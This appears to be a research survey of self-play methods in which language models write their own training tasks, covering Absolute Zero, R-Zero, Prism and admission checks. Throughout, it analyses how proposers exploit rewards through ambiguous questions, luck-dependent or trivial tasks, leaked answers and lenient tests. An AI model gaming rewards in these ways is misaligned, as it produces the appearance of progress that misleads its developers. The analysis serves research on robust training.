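
Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play in 2017, well before language-model agents. One policy, Alice, does something in a simulated environment, and a second policy, Bob, has to undo it or repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are proportional to

$$R_{\text{Alice}} = \max(0,\; t_B - t_A) \qquad R_{\text{Bob}} = -t_B$$

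A trivial task earns Alice nothing because Bob finishes it as fast as she did. She also can't set an impossible task, because she has to carry it out first. When Bob has to undo her actions, this guarantee holds only if the actions are reversible. Each step Alice takes lowers her reward, which pushes her towards the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

If Bob runs out of time, the rule counts all the steps left after Alice's turn as his time. Suppose Alice and Bob share 80 steps, and Alice sets a task that took her five. She earns 20 − 5 = 15 if Bob completes it in 20 steps, but 75 − 5 = 70 if he never completes it. This is fine if Bob can learn the task, because Alice then stops earning a reward for it. If he can't, for example because he has to reproduce the result of a chance event, Alice can keep setting it for the same reward.

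AMIGo (Campero, Raileanu et al., 2020) removes the reward for impossible tasks. A teacher picks a goal in a grid world and a student tries to reach it. The teacher gains $\alpha$ if the student needs at least $t^*$ steps, and loses $\beta$ if the student gets there sooner or never gets there. The threshold $t^*$ rises as the student succeeds, so the teacher has to pick goals that take more steps. But the number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty. A goal at the end of a long empty corridor can take as many steps as one behind a locked door, but the student learns to look for a key only from the goal behind the door.

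### Rewards for failure

Absolute Zero gives one language model both roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, define the ideal reward for a task as the improvement that the solver would gain by training on it. The reward they actually use depends only on the solve rate $s$:

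$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward is based on how often the solver currently fails a task, on the assumption that the solver would learn from it. The reward is highest at the lowest solve rate above zero, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult tasks earn the most. With eight attempts per task, a task that the solver completes once earns 0.875 and one that it completes four times earns 0.5. The proposer therefore earns the most from nearly impossible tasks, including those that the solver only gets right by luck.

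The interpreter rules out some bad tasks. If the solver has to predict a program's output, there is one right answer and the proposer can't get it wrong. Asking the solver to reconstruct a program is less safe, because many programs fit the same examples. If 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4, the rule could be "square the number" or "multiply by three and subtract two", which give different outputs for 3. The proposer adds a message to help the solver choose, but the admission check doesn't constrain this message, so a vague one would leave the solver guessing. Zhao and colleagues don't report seeing this.

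Zhao and colleagues did see some easy tasks. To make programs harder over time, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, but it often just called the old program and returned the result, which added no difficulty. The reward did little to discourage this, since a copy of a program that the solver often fails earns as much as the original. Other programs contained global variables that gave away the answer. When the researchers removed these variables, performance on the self-play tasks fell, so they kept them. They suggest that the solver may learn something even when it can see the answer, but one would also expect a drop if it had been copying answers.

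The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and it gets more reward as proposer when it does badly as solver. The training algorithm prevents it from failing on purpose by keeping the rewards for the two roles separate, even though the roles share weights. It rewards each solver attempt only for being correct, and compares it only with other attempts in the same role on the same type of task.

Despite these problems, Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7B model already trained on code from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, without any human-written tasks. The new average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated data.

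### Rewards for conflicting answers

R-Zero works without an interpreter or any other outside source of answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, and train them in turn. The solver answers each proposed mathematics question ten times. If $a$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

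$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

The last term penalizes repetition, and $|C|$ is the number of similarly worded questions in a batch of $B$. The first part has the same form as the reward in *Explorer-Zero*, except that agreement between answers replaces the true solve rate.

The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those whose most common answer appeared three to seven times out of ten. The solver trains on these with a self-consistency reward, so the system supplies both the questions and the answers.

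A question that gets the same answer every time earns no reward. One that gets ten different answers earns at most 0.2, and the filter removes it. But any question that splits the answers about evenly earns a high reward, whatever causes the split.

| Rule | Proposer's reward | Intended effect | Degenerate optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat bonus | $b$ if the solver succeeds | Achievable tasks | Trivial tasks |
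| Asymmetric self-play | $\max(0, t_B - t_A)$ | Tasks just beyond the solver's ability | Short tasks that are impossible for the solver to learn |
| AMIGo | $+\alpha$ if the solver takes at least $t^*$ steps; $-\beta$ if it is faster or fails | Reachable tasks that need effort | Needlessly long tasks |
| Absolute Zero | $1-s$ if $0<s<1$; otherwise 0 | Hard but solvable tasks | Needlessly complex tasks, or tasks that the solver completes only by luck |
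| R-Zero | $1-2\lvert a-\tfrac12\rvert$, minus a repetition penalty | Varied questions at the edge of the solver's ability | Ambiguous questions, or the same few templates in every batch |

These are the tasks that a perfect optimiser might settle on. A real proposer only finds them if training happens to lead there.

### A question that never gets easier

Suppose the proposer writes many versions of this question, with different names and numbers: "A shop sells apples in boxes of 6 or 8. Mia buys 5 boxes. How many apples does she have?" The answer could be 30 or 40, depending on the box size, and for each version the proposer picks one of the two answers at random to record as correct. The solver can only guess, so its solve rate $s$ stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Under the reward $1 - 2|s - 0.5|$, each new version therefore earns the maximum of 1.

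Now suppose the proposer writes questions about compound interest, which the solver also gets right half the time at first, so they earn a reward of 1 too. As the solver learns from them, its solve rate rises to 0.9 and the reward falls to $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The better a question teaches the solver, the sooner its reward falls. If the proposer then writes one question of each kind, GRPO gives the apple question an advantage of +1 and the interest question an advantage of −1.

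Aiming for a solve rate of one half makes sense because the variance of a pass/fail result, $s(1-s)$, is highest there. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) proves that training on questions with high variance maximises the model's expected improvement. In its experiments, this cut the number of training steps by up to two thirds. However, the questions came from existing datasets, and most of them presumably have a definite answer. A proposer rewarded for variance can keep writing questions whose answers are effectively random. Variance is therefore a poor target for a model that writes questions, though it is a useful guide for choosing among reasonable ones.

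*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which is about training agents to use image tools, raises a similar objection to R-Zero's reward. A high score indicates that a question confuses the solver, but not that solving it would make the solver better at using tools.

In R-Zero, the numbers are slightly different because there is no answer key. When two answers are equally likely, the solver's ten attempts rarely split exactly five to five, so the question earns an average reward of about 0.75 before any repetition penalty. A question with three equally likely answers earns about 0.87 and passes the filter 99% of the time. The reward for an ambiguous question can also fall during training. If most votes go to 30, the solver can learn always to assume boxes of 6, which makes its answers agree and lowers the reward. But the solver has learned only an arbitrary convention, and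 the proposer can move on to another ambiguity.

Ambiguity seems to be less common in practice than this incentive would suggest. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a modified R-Zero for five rounds with two sizes of model, then had another model check the questions that passed the difficulty filter. About 90% had a determinate answer, but the proposer's answer was correct for only about 30%. Wrong answers were therefore much more common than ambiguous questions in these runs, although designers of other systems, such as Skill Self-Play, have had to deal with ill-posed tasks.

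### What happened to R-Zero's questions

Several groups have trained models with R-Zero or a close variant and then examined the questions. They found different kinds of drift.

Huang and colleagues report that the questions became harder. A solver saved after the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, with GPT-4o providing the reference answers. But that solver had an advantage on the first round's questions because it had trained on questions from that round. The original model, which hadn't trained on questions from any round, scored 48% on the first round, 52.5% on the second and 44% on the third. With 200 questions per round, the four-point drop from the first round to the third could easily be chance.

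The decline in label quality is clearer. The majority answer was correct for 79% of the first round's questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to about 49 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Wrong labels may well have caused the drop in scores, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes in the questions.

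Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that R-Zero's questions first became less varied and then much longer. A measure of how many different word pairs they contained fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered mostly because longer questions contain more word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to length rather than deeper reasoning, but they didn't test it by removing the extra text. The repetition penalty may have contributed, since padding makes two similar questions share a smaller proportion of their words. In their own system, R-Few, human-written examples kept question length stable. The convoluted theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play are a similar problem.

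The questions can also look varied while repeating the same idea, which Li, He and colleagues call the diversity illusion in *R-Diverse* (2026). In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) looked for this by sorting questions by meaning into 128 topics. Questions from the untrained model covered 89 topics, but after R-Zero training they covered only 65. More than a third of the questions after training fell into a single topic, and almost all of those asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

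R-Zero's repetition penalty is too weak to stop the proposer from reusing templates. It compares wording instead of meaning, and only within a batch, so the proposer can use the same templates again in the next one. Even if it grouped together every question from a template that filled a third of the batch, it would subtract only 0.33 from a reward of up to 1. And if all the questions in a GRPO group come from the same template, they usually receive the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO compares their rewards. The penalty still helps, since removing it lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B by about three points.

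### Do the questions become easier?

Dineen and colleagues provide the best evidence that these agents drift towards easy tasks. Between the first and second rounds, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8B model. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions produced agreement in the target range of 0.3 to 0.7. The prompt asked for competition-level mathematics, but a typical question was how many batches a girl needs to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each.

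Some standard measures of diversity did not show the change. The overlap in wording between questions stayed flat, and so did the share of questions unlike any from earlier rounds.

Agreement can rise even if the questions don't change, because the solver improves and its answers become more consistent. Part of the jump probably occurred because the proposer didn't make its questions harder fast enough to match the solver's improvement. Having one fixed model answer questions from every round would separate the two effects. But questions like the one about cookies suggest that the proposer was writing easy questions, whether its questions were getting harder or easier overall.

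The reward didn't favour this drift towards easy questions. In Dineen and colleagues' version, a question with agreement above 0.7 gets no reward, so the proposer would have done better with harder ones. But once most of its questions are too easy, GRPO has few rewarded questions to learn from. If 6.4% of questions fall in the target range, about 77% of groups of four contain none, and those groups provide no gradient towards harder questions. Huang and colleagues' original formula has no such cutoff, and a question with agreement of 0.86 still gets a reward of 0.28. This provides a gradient back towards harder questions, so the drift may be partly specific to Dineen and colleagues' version.

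These results don't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured difficulty only after filtering. A proposer can write mostly easy questions while the few that pass the filter become harder. In that case, the solver never trains on the easy questions, and the main drawbacks are wasted computation and a smaller training set.

Agents that write their own practice tasks do sometimes drift towards easy ones, but the evidence for other failures is broader. Three separate analyses of R-Zero found repetition, and two found wrong answers. Where easy questions took over, the likely cause was a lack of useful reward, whereas an agent that earns a bonus for reaching its own milestones gets more reward by setting easy ones. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which proposers settle on tasks that the solver has already mastered.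 But it relies on other papers for this, and its own experiment shows only that gains shrink over repeated rounds, not that the tasks became easier.

The reward formula doesn't determine the drift by itself. Nearly the same formula led to long questions in one group's runs and simple word problems in another's. The model, the batch size, the filter and chance probably all matter too.

Training the proposer doesn't always produce most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer, which produced about a third of R-Zero's full gain in mathematics for Qwen3-4B and two thirds for Qwen3-8B. A developer with a model like Qwen3-8B could skip the proposer's reward, avoid the drift it causes, and still keep most of the improvement.

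### Keeping the questions varied

Dineen and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by limiting the words the proposer could use. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens and changes the selection for every batch. This prevents the proposer from relying on one fixed template, though it can still work around any particular missing word.

With the 8B model, blocking 25% of tokens raised the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so ordinary self-play had barely helped. The 4B model's score rose from 38.3 to 39.3 with 15% of tokens blocked, but fell to 36.5 with 25% blocked.

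Vocabulary dropout also made the questions less reliable. Among the 8B model's questions that passed the difficulty filter, the share that were ill-posed rose from about 9% to 21%. But nearly three times as many questions passed, so the number with correct answers still doubled, from 163 to 325. Dineen and colleagues also trained a fresh 4B model on questions whose answers an outside model had confirmed. It averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones. This suggests that the dropout questions were more useful, beyond their effect on the noisy reward.

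Mishra's method, Prism, rewards the proposer directly for covering neglected topics. The reward is

$$r = g(a)\left(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}\right), \qquad g(a) = 1 - \frac{|a - 0.75|}{0.4}$$

if $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise. Here $a$ is again the agreement among the solver's answers, $n_c$ is a running count of questions on topic $c$, and $\bar{n}$ is the average count over all topics. An equally difficult question earns nearly six times as much on an unvisited topic as on one visited five times more often than average. Unlike R-Zero's penalty, the count carries over from one round to the next.

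The difficulty window does little to discourage ambiguous questions. If $a$ were the true solve rate, a coin-flip question would earn $g = 0.375$ instead of the maximum. But $a$ measures agreement, and eight random answers to a yes-or-no question usually split unevenly, which puts $a$ above 0.5. On average such a question earns about 0.67, slightly more than a sound question with agreement of 0.9. The topic bonus then multiplies the reward for both ambiguous and sound questions.

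Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 topics, compared with 65 for R-Zero. Mishra reports that Prism's solver beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC (high-school competition problems) and by 3.68 on Minerva Math (undergraduate problems). These gains are less certain than they appear. Mishra says that the R-Zero figures come from a new run under the same conditions, but all seven match, to the last decimal, the scores that Huang and colleagues published. When Yu and colleagues re-ran R-Zero on the same base model for their R-Few experiments, it scored 48.2 on AMC, about nine points below the published figure, a gap more than twice the size of Prism's gain.

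Separate tests of Prism's parts also show smaller effects. On a set of 500 problems, adding the topic bonus alone raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5%, a gain of about four problems. The full method reached 81.0%, but changing the bonus's weight from 5 to either 1 or 8 lowered accuracy below R-Zero's.

Prism's curriculum also relies partly on outside data. Its topics come from about 12,500 problems in the training portion of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and they stay fixed throughout training, so the proposer can't change them to make its questions look more varied. But the topics also steer the proposer towards subjects that people considered worth testing, and the 500 test problems come from the same dataset. Some of any gain may therefore come from this human guidance rather than from variety itself.

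### Learnable information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) gives a more general explanation of why self-play stalls. Wei Liu and colleagues argue that it advances only while the tasks contain something the solver can still learn. Adding questions, making them harder or rewording them doesn't help if they contain no new structure.

A solve rate can't measure this because it describes the solver at one moment. A simple alternative is to let a model work through a series of questions and record how surprising it finds each correct answer before training on it. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, its surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The learnable information is then roughly the total surprise above the level that remains at the end:

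$$I \approx \sum_i \left(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the surprise at question $i$. For the apple questions, every answer costs 1 bit from beginning to end, so $I$ is zero. For trivial questions, the surprise is close to zero throughout, so $I$ is again about zero. The compound-interest questions also start at 1 bit, but the surprise falls to 0.15 bits as the model's accuracy reaches 90%. Only they count as learnable.

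Liu and colleagues applied a more careful version of this idea, called epiplexity, to self-play. Dineen and colleagues also measured epiplexity and found that it stopped changing after R-Zero's second round. With vocabulary dropout, it kept changing and was about 35% higher. Epiplexity therefore revealed stagnation that the two standard diversity measures did not show. But it takes more computation than a solve rate, because it requires training a model on the questions to find out what the model can learn from them.

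Rewarding the proposer for learnable information would stop it from gaining by writing questions whose answers are coin flips, but it could still gain from useless conventions. If it always meant boxes of 6 without saying so, the solver would soon learn to assume 6. The solver's surprise would fall from 1 bit to almost nothing, so the questions would score as highly learnable, even though the solver had learned only how this proposer writes questions. Distinguishing this from progress in mathematics requires a test that the proposer didn't write.

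## Does checking milestones before they are used prevent the drift?

Checking proposed tasks before they are used prevents some kinds of drift, and in one experiment training worked only with the check. A check can catch tasks that are broken or ambiguous, or whose recorded answer is wrong, but it doesn't catch trivial tasks, because they are usually valid.

### The same training with and without a check

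*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a single 4B model as both proposer and solver, in a setup modelled on Absolute Zero. The solver's only task was to predict what the proposer's Python program would print. The admission check, called a data gate, runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish without an error and print the same output. With the check off, every proposal the system can parse enters the pool of training tasks.

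They combined the check with two rewards for each role. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output. Under the alternative, a self-consistency reward, each attempt earns $k/16$, where $k$ is the number of the solver's 16 attempts at the program that give the same answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the share of eight further attempts that the solver gets right. A grounded proposer takes the right answer from the interpreter, and an ungrounded one uses the answer it wrote itself.

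| Proposer | Solver | Check | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in a simpler language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
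| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the check, while every run without it ended below 1%, far worse than the untrained model. The model also improved with the check and collapsed without it on separate tests of two related skills, working out a program's input and writing code.

With the check on, a solver without access to correct answers scored almost as well as one with access (0.67 against 0.71). This is surprising because self-consistency rewards have often led to collapse elsewhere. However, these runs lasted at most 700 steps, and even the most stable self-consistency training that He and colleagues found lasted only about 1,000 steps before collapsing. The check may therefore have only delayed the collapse.

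### Two routes to collapse

Without the check, the pool includes programs that crash. Suppose the solver tries to predict the output of one, and ten of its 16 attempts answer 0 while six answer 1. Under the self-consistency reward, each 0 earns 10/16 and each 1 earns 6/16. Their advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29, so training pushes the model towards 0, although neither answer is right. Once all 16 attempts answer 0, they all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the reward can no longer move the model away from that answer. A valid program at least has a correct answer that the attempts could converge on.

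Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. Without the check, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. Bad tasks came to earn higher rewards than clean ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Low rewards alone wouldn't have reduced the bad tasks' influence either, because GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task.

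Grounded solvers collapsed for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output varied between runs, for example because Python can print the items of a set in a different order each time. The recorded output is only one of several possible outputs, so even a solver that works through the program without error often gives a different one and is marked wrong. The proposer's reward encourages such programs. Under the rule as the paper states it, a program that the solver never predicts correctly gets the full reward of 1, whereas in Absolute Zero it gets nothing.

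Uninformative rewards don't fully explain the result, though. A solver that gets no useful feedback should stay near its starting accuracy of 14%, but these solvers fell below 1%. Training must have taught them to answer wrongly, or in a form that the grader rejects. The proposer and the solver share weights, so training the model to write strange programs may have damaged its ability to predict what ordinary ones do.

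In the self-consistency runs without the check, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's answers than when it used the proposer's own. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's attempts reach agreement faster. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it then reaches the useless solution sooner.

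This explanation is hard to reconcile with the runs that used the check. The check admits only clean programs, so it should have sped up the collapse, but it prevented the collapse instead. Another possible cause is the reward formula, which rewards a grounded proposer most for programs that the solver gets wrong. On those programs, a reward for agreement usually strengthens a wrong answer. But the proposer has the same incentive when the check is on, so neither mechanism seems to be enough without some invalid programs in the pool. The paradox also may not be general, since in the simpler language the solver trained with a grounded proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other solver.

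### How much can the check let through?

Pu and colleagues then made the check leaky by admitting each failing program with probability $\varepsilon$. They used an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency reward for the solver.

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap between the training reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). That accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but fell to 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. A mixed score, which averages in easier problems and other kinds of task, was 0.329 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, slightly above its pre-training value of 0.313. It fell below that value only at $\varepsilon = 0.7$.

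The leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a share $f$ of proposals fail the check, the invalid share of newly admitted tasks is

$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{(1-f) + \varepsilon f}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, invalid programs make up 29% of those that pass the check if half the proposals are invalid, and 78% if nine in ten are. As a proposer drifts towards invalid programs, their share of what passes therefore grows, even if the check's error rate stays the same. This may be part of the reason accuracy collapsed so abruptly between 20% and 40%.

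At a leak rate of 40%, the model had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising, but a developer who watched only the mixed score would have seen nothing wrong. So it's important to test that skill separately. It also helps to compare the mixed score with what training normally achieves. At that leak rate, the score looked fine compared with its starting value of 0.313, but it reached 0.619 when training used the strict check.

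The earliest warning in this experiment came from the training data. When a program can determine the right answer, a developer can independently grade a sample of the training attempts and compare those grades with the rewards the attempts earned. The gap between grades and rewards widened well before accuracy fell. But it also widened at leak rates that did little measurable harm, so it is better treated as a reason to inspect the admitted tasks than as proof that training is failing.

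Even a small leak may be less safe than these figures suggest. In another run, Pu and colleagues used the strict check for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failing programs. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. Strangely, this leak did more damage than the same leak from the beginning. The paper gives one figure per setting without error margins, so the most likely explanation is that individual runs vary a lot. The exact thresholds probably vary too.

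### Why noisy verifiers do less damage

Experiments on fixed sets of tasks have found much more tolerance for verifier errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts correct answers at a true-positive rate TPR and wrong answers at a false-positive rate FPR. On average, a correct answer earns $J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ more than a wrong one. This extends the earlier calculation for randomly flipped verdicts to verifiers that make one kind of error more often than the other. The model improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. In the paper's analysis, noise slows learning without changing where it ends while $J$ stays positive, and at $J = 0.5$ training takes roughly twice as many steps as without noise.

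An experiment tested this by training a 3B model on 10,239 Python problems. The model scored 12.8% before training, 20.8% after training with a perfect verifier, and 18.6% with $J = 0.7$. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0% when the verifier's only errors were rejecting correct answers and 14.6% when its only errors were accepting wrong ones. With $J = -0.1$, its score fell to 0.16%. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up.

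Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance when they trained an 8B model on 374 short Python exercises. With up to 20% of verdicts wrong, the model's average test score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with correct verdicts. At 30%, it lost about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. From 40%, the score dropped sharply.

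These errors were also about as harmless as errors can be, because Plesner and colleagues either left a group's verdicts alone or flipped all of them. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so at error rates below one half the update is still in the right direction on average. At an error rate of 10%, flipping the verdicts on individual attempts instead gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups. Errors from a real model judge can be much more harmful. When a 4B model predicted whether each test would pass, the trained model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With a 30B judge, it was 0.871.

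Pu and colleagues connect these results to their own by treating the admission check as a classifier. It admits every valid program and a share $\varepsilon$ of invalid ones, so $J = 1 - \varepsilon$. Their solver collapsed at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, or $J = 0.6$, whereas Rad and colleagues still saw improvement at $J = 0.3$. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play amplifies noise, because bad tasks in the pool change what the proposer writes next.

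That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. In the fixed-task experiments, the questions were sound, but a verifier sometimes marked answers wrongly. In the leak experiment, some questions had no right answer, and the solver's reward was never based on whether its answers were correct. A better test would put the same share of invalid programs into a fixed set of tasks and train a solver on that set with the same self-consistency reward. If that solver also collapsed, the cause would be the bad tasks rather than the feedback between the two roles.

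### Is a check always necessary?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict check is enough for stability under any of their rewards, and that none of the rewards is enough without the check. The second claim is broader than their own experiments support.

The paper repeated the training in a small language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Every expression that runs has exactly one integer as its value, so a proposer has no ambiguity to exploit. Without the check, the two grounded solvers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the 0.53 they started from. Each score comes from 150 problems, so differences of four or five points could easily be chance. The self-consistency solvers still collapsed, to 0.38 and 0.18. The paper attributes the grounded solvers' stability to the interpreter, which it says acts as an implicit check.

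A grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse where the environment already excluded ambiguous tasks. It's unclear whether it was also enough for learning, since the solvers with the check reached 0.60 to 0.63. One reason for those scores may be that the check in this language also rejects expressions that are unambiguous when they run but fail on some inputs, for instance by dividing by zero.

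The experiments also covered a narrow range of rewards. Every proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. None lost reward for proposing a program that crashed, whereas the proposer in Wei and colleagues' bug-planting system loses reward when a bug fails the automatic checks. A similar penalty would probably help, but it requires running the check anyway. The designer then has to decide whether the result should control what enters the pool, what the proposer earns, or both.

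### What other systems check

Running a program twice works as a check for output prediction because the task is the program. An agent's tasks are usually written in ordinary language, so more can go wrong. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write tasks for itself in four simulated settings, including an online shop and an airline's booking system. Each task has four parts: an instruction, test code that decides whether the agent succeeded, an example solution, and three examples of failure. An automatic check admits a task only if the test code runs, accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. For a milestone such as "reproduce the crash", the equivalent would be code that detects the crash, a script that triggers it, and a few scripts that don't.

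Only 5.2% of proposals passed the full check. The test code ran in 47.7% of all proposals, and in 9.5% it also accepted the example solution.

The failure examples were essential. Requiring the solution to pass removes many impossible tasks, but it also favours tests that accept anything. Suppose one test in ten is this lenient, and the proposer's solution passes a sound test only 15% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, all 10 with lenient tests remain, along with about 14 of the 90 with sound ones, so the share with lenient tests rises from 10% to over 40%. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they inspected 50 attempts by hand. Adding the failure examples removed every case in which the agent earned a reward without doing what the instruction asked.

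The simplest failure example is an agent that does nothing, and testing a milestone against it would catch one that the agent has already met. Human designers can miss such cases too. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of the airline tasks in an existing benchmark counted as solved if the agent took no action, so they left those tasks out.

The check didn't catch incomplete instructions. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order, but the test code accepts only one specific order. The proposer's solution returns that order, so the task passes the check, and an agent that picks another recent order gets no reward. This is the same problem as with the boxes of apples, and it is hard to detect by running code.

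Training on the checked tasks raised the model's average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%. Training with an earlier method, in which the model wrote only the instructions and judged its own success, raised it to 12.9%. When the model learned by imitating a stronger one, the two sets of tasks gave similar results (32.2% and 30.1%). Imitation used all of the stronger model's attempts, successful or not, so faulty rewards couldn't do harm. This suggests that much of the benefit came from more reliable rewards, although the new method also let the model explore each setting before writing tasks.

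But Zhou and colleagues never trained the proposer, so it was not rewarded for finding weaknesses in the check. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the proposer and applied the check to both the pool and the reward. The proposer gets the same difficulty reward as in *Explorer-Zero* for a valid task and nothing for an invalid one. In their tool-use experiments, a valid task must have the right format, and the most common of the solver's ten answers must match the proposer's. The system then keeps only tasks with a solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75. For half of the tasks, the proposer also works from a "skill", a reusable package of instructions, examples and validation code for one kind of task.

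The tasks written without skills still drifted towards easy ones. Their average solve rate was about 0.75, compared with 0.57 for tasks written with skills and 0.70 in a comparison system that used no skills. The validity check may contribute to this drift. If a task's recorded answer is right but the solver usually gives some other answer, the check rejects the task as inconsistent. This protects the solver from wrong labels, but it also removes valid tasks that the solver usually gets wrong.

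A check also can't supply good tasks that the proposer can't write. Self-play without skills raised Qwen3-4B's average tool-use score from 60.2 to 64.1, and adding skills raised it to 66.7. Ministral-3-8B, which could hardly write a valid task by itself, went from 20.7 to 20.8 without skills and to 63.6 with them.

### Valid but trivial

A milestone can pass every validity check described here and still be nearly worthless as practice. Suppose the agent repairing a program proposes the milestone "open the file". The test code runs and gives the same result twice. An example solution passes the test, doing nothing fails it, and all of the solver's attempts get the same result.

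A difficulty filter would reject it, because the solver succeeds every time. But a strict filter can leave the solver with very little to train on. Late in training with the strict check, fewer than 1% of proposals in Pu and colleagues' system were still eligible for the pool. They attribute this to the system's difficulty limits rather than the validity check, because letting invalid programs through at rates of up to 20% didn't raise the share. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. The paper's settings imply 128 proposals per step, so an eligibility rate of 0.7% adds about one new task per step.

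A task can also pass both tests and be useless. "Count how often the letter e appears in this file" has one right answer that a program can check, and a language model might well get it right half the time, but practising it wouldn't help the agent repair software.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, provide some evidence that validity and usefulness need separate rewards. They trained an 8B model on optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan that meets a set of constraints. The proposer writes a description in ordinary language, a mathematical model and code. Existing optimisation software then solves the mathematical model. The proposer's reward is

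$$R = R_{\text{valid}} \times R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{struct}}$$

The first factor is 0 unless the software finds an optimal solution. The second is lower if the proposer's code doesn't reproduce that solution. The third rises with the amount of real structure in the problem, such as constraints that the solver has to consider together because they share variables. The system also discards problems that the solver always or never gets right, and limits how many can have the same type and size.

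The full system averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks. The average fell to 76.7% when Jiang and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of 1 for a correct problem and 0 for anything else, and to 75.1% when they didn't train the proposer at all. Rewarding only correctness therefore added just 1.6 points over no training, while the finer-grained reward added another 4.9. That reward also gave partial credit for valid problems with faulty code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

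The structure score is still the designers' estimate of what makes a problem useful. They update its target using problems the solver currently finds moderately difficult, but the score doesn't measure whether training on a problem improves the solver. A proposer could earn a high score by linking many constraints in a way the solver already handles well. The validity check tests the mathematical model and the code but not whether the description matches them, so a description that leaves out a constraint would pass. The system would then discard the problem only if the solver never arrived at the expected answer.

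## Does it help to judge milestones by progress on an outside goal?

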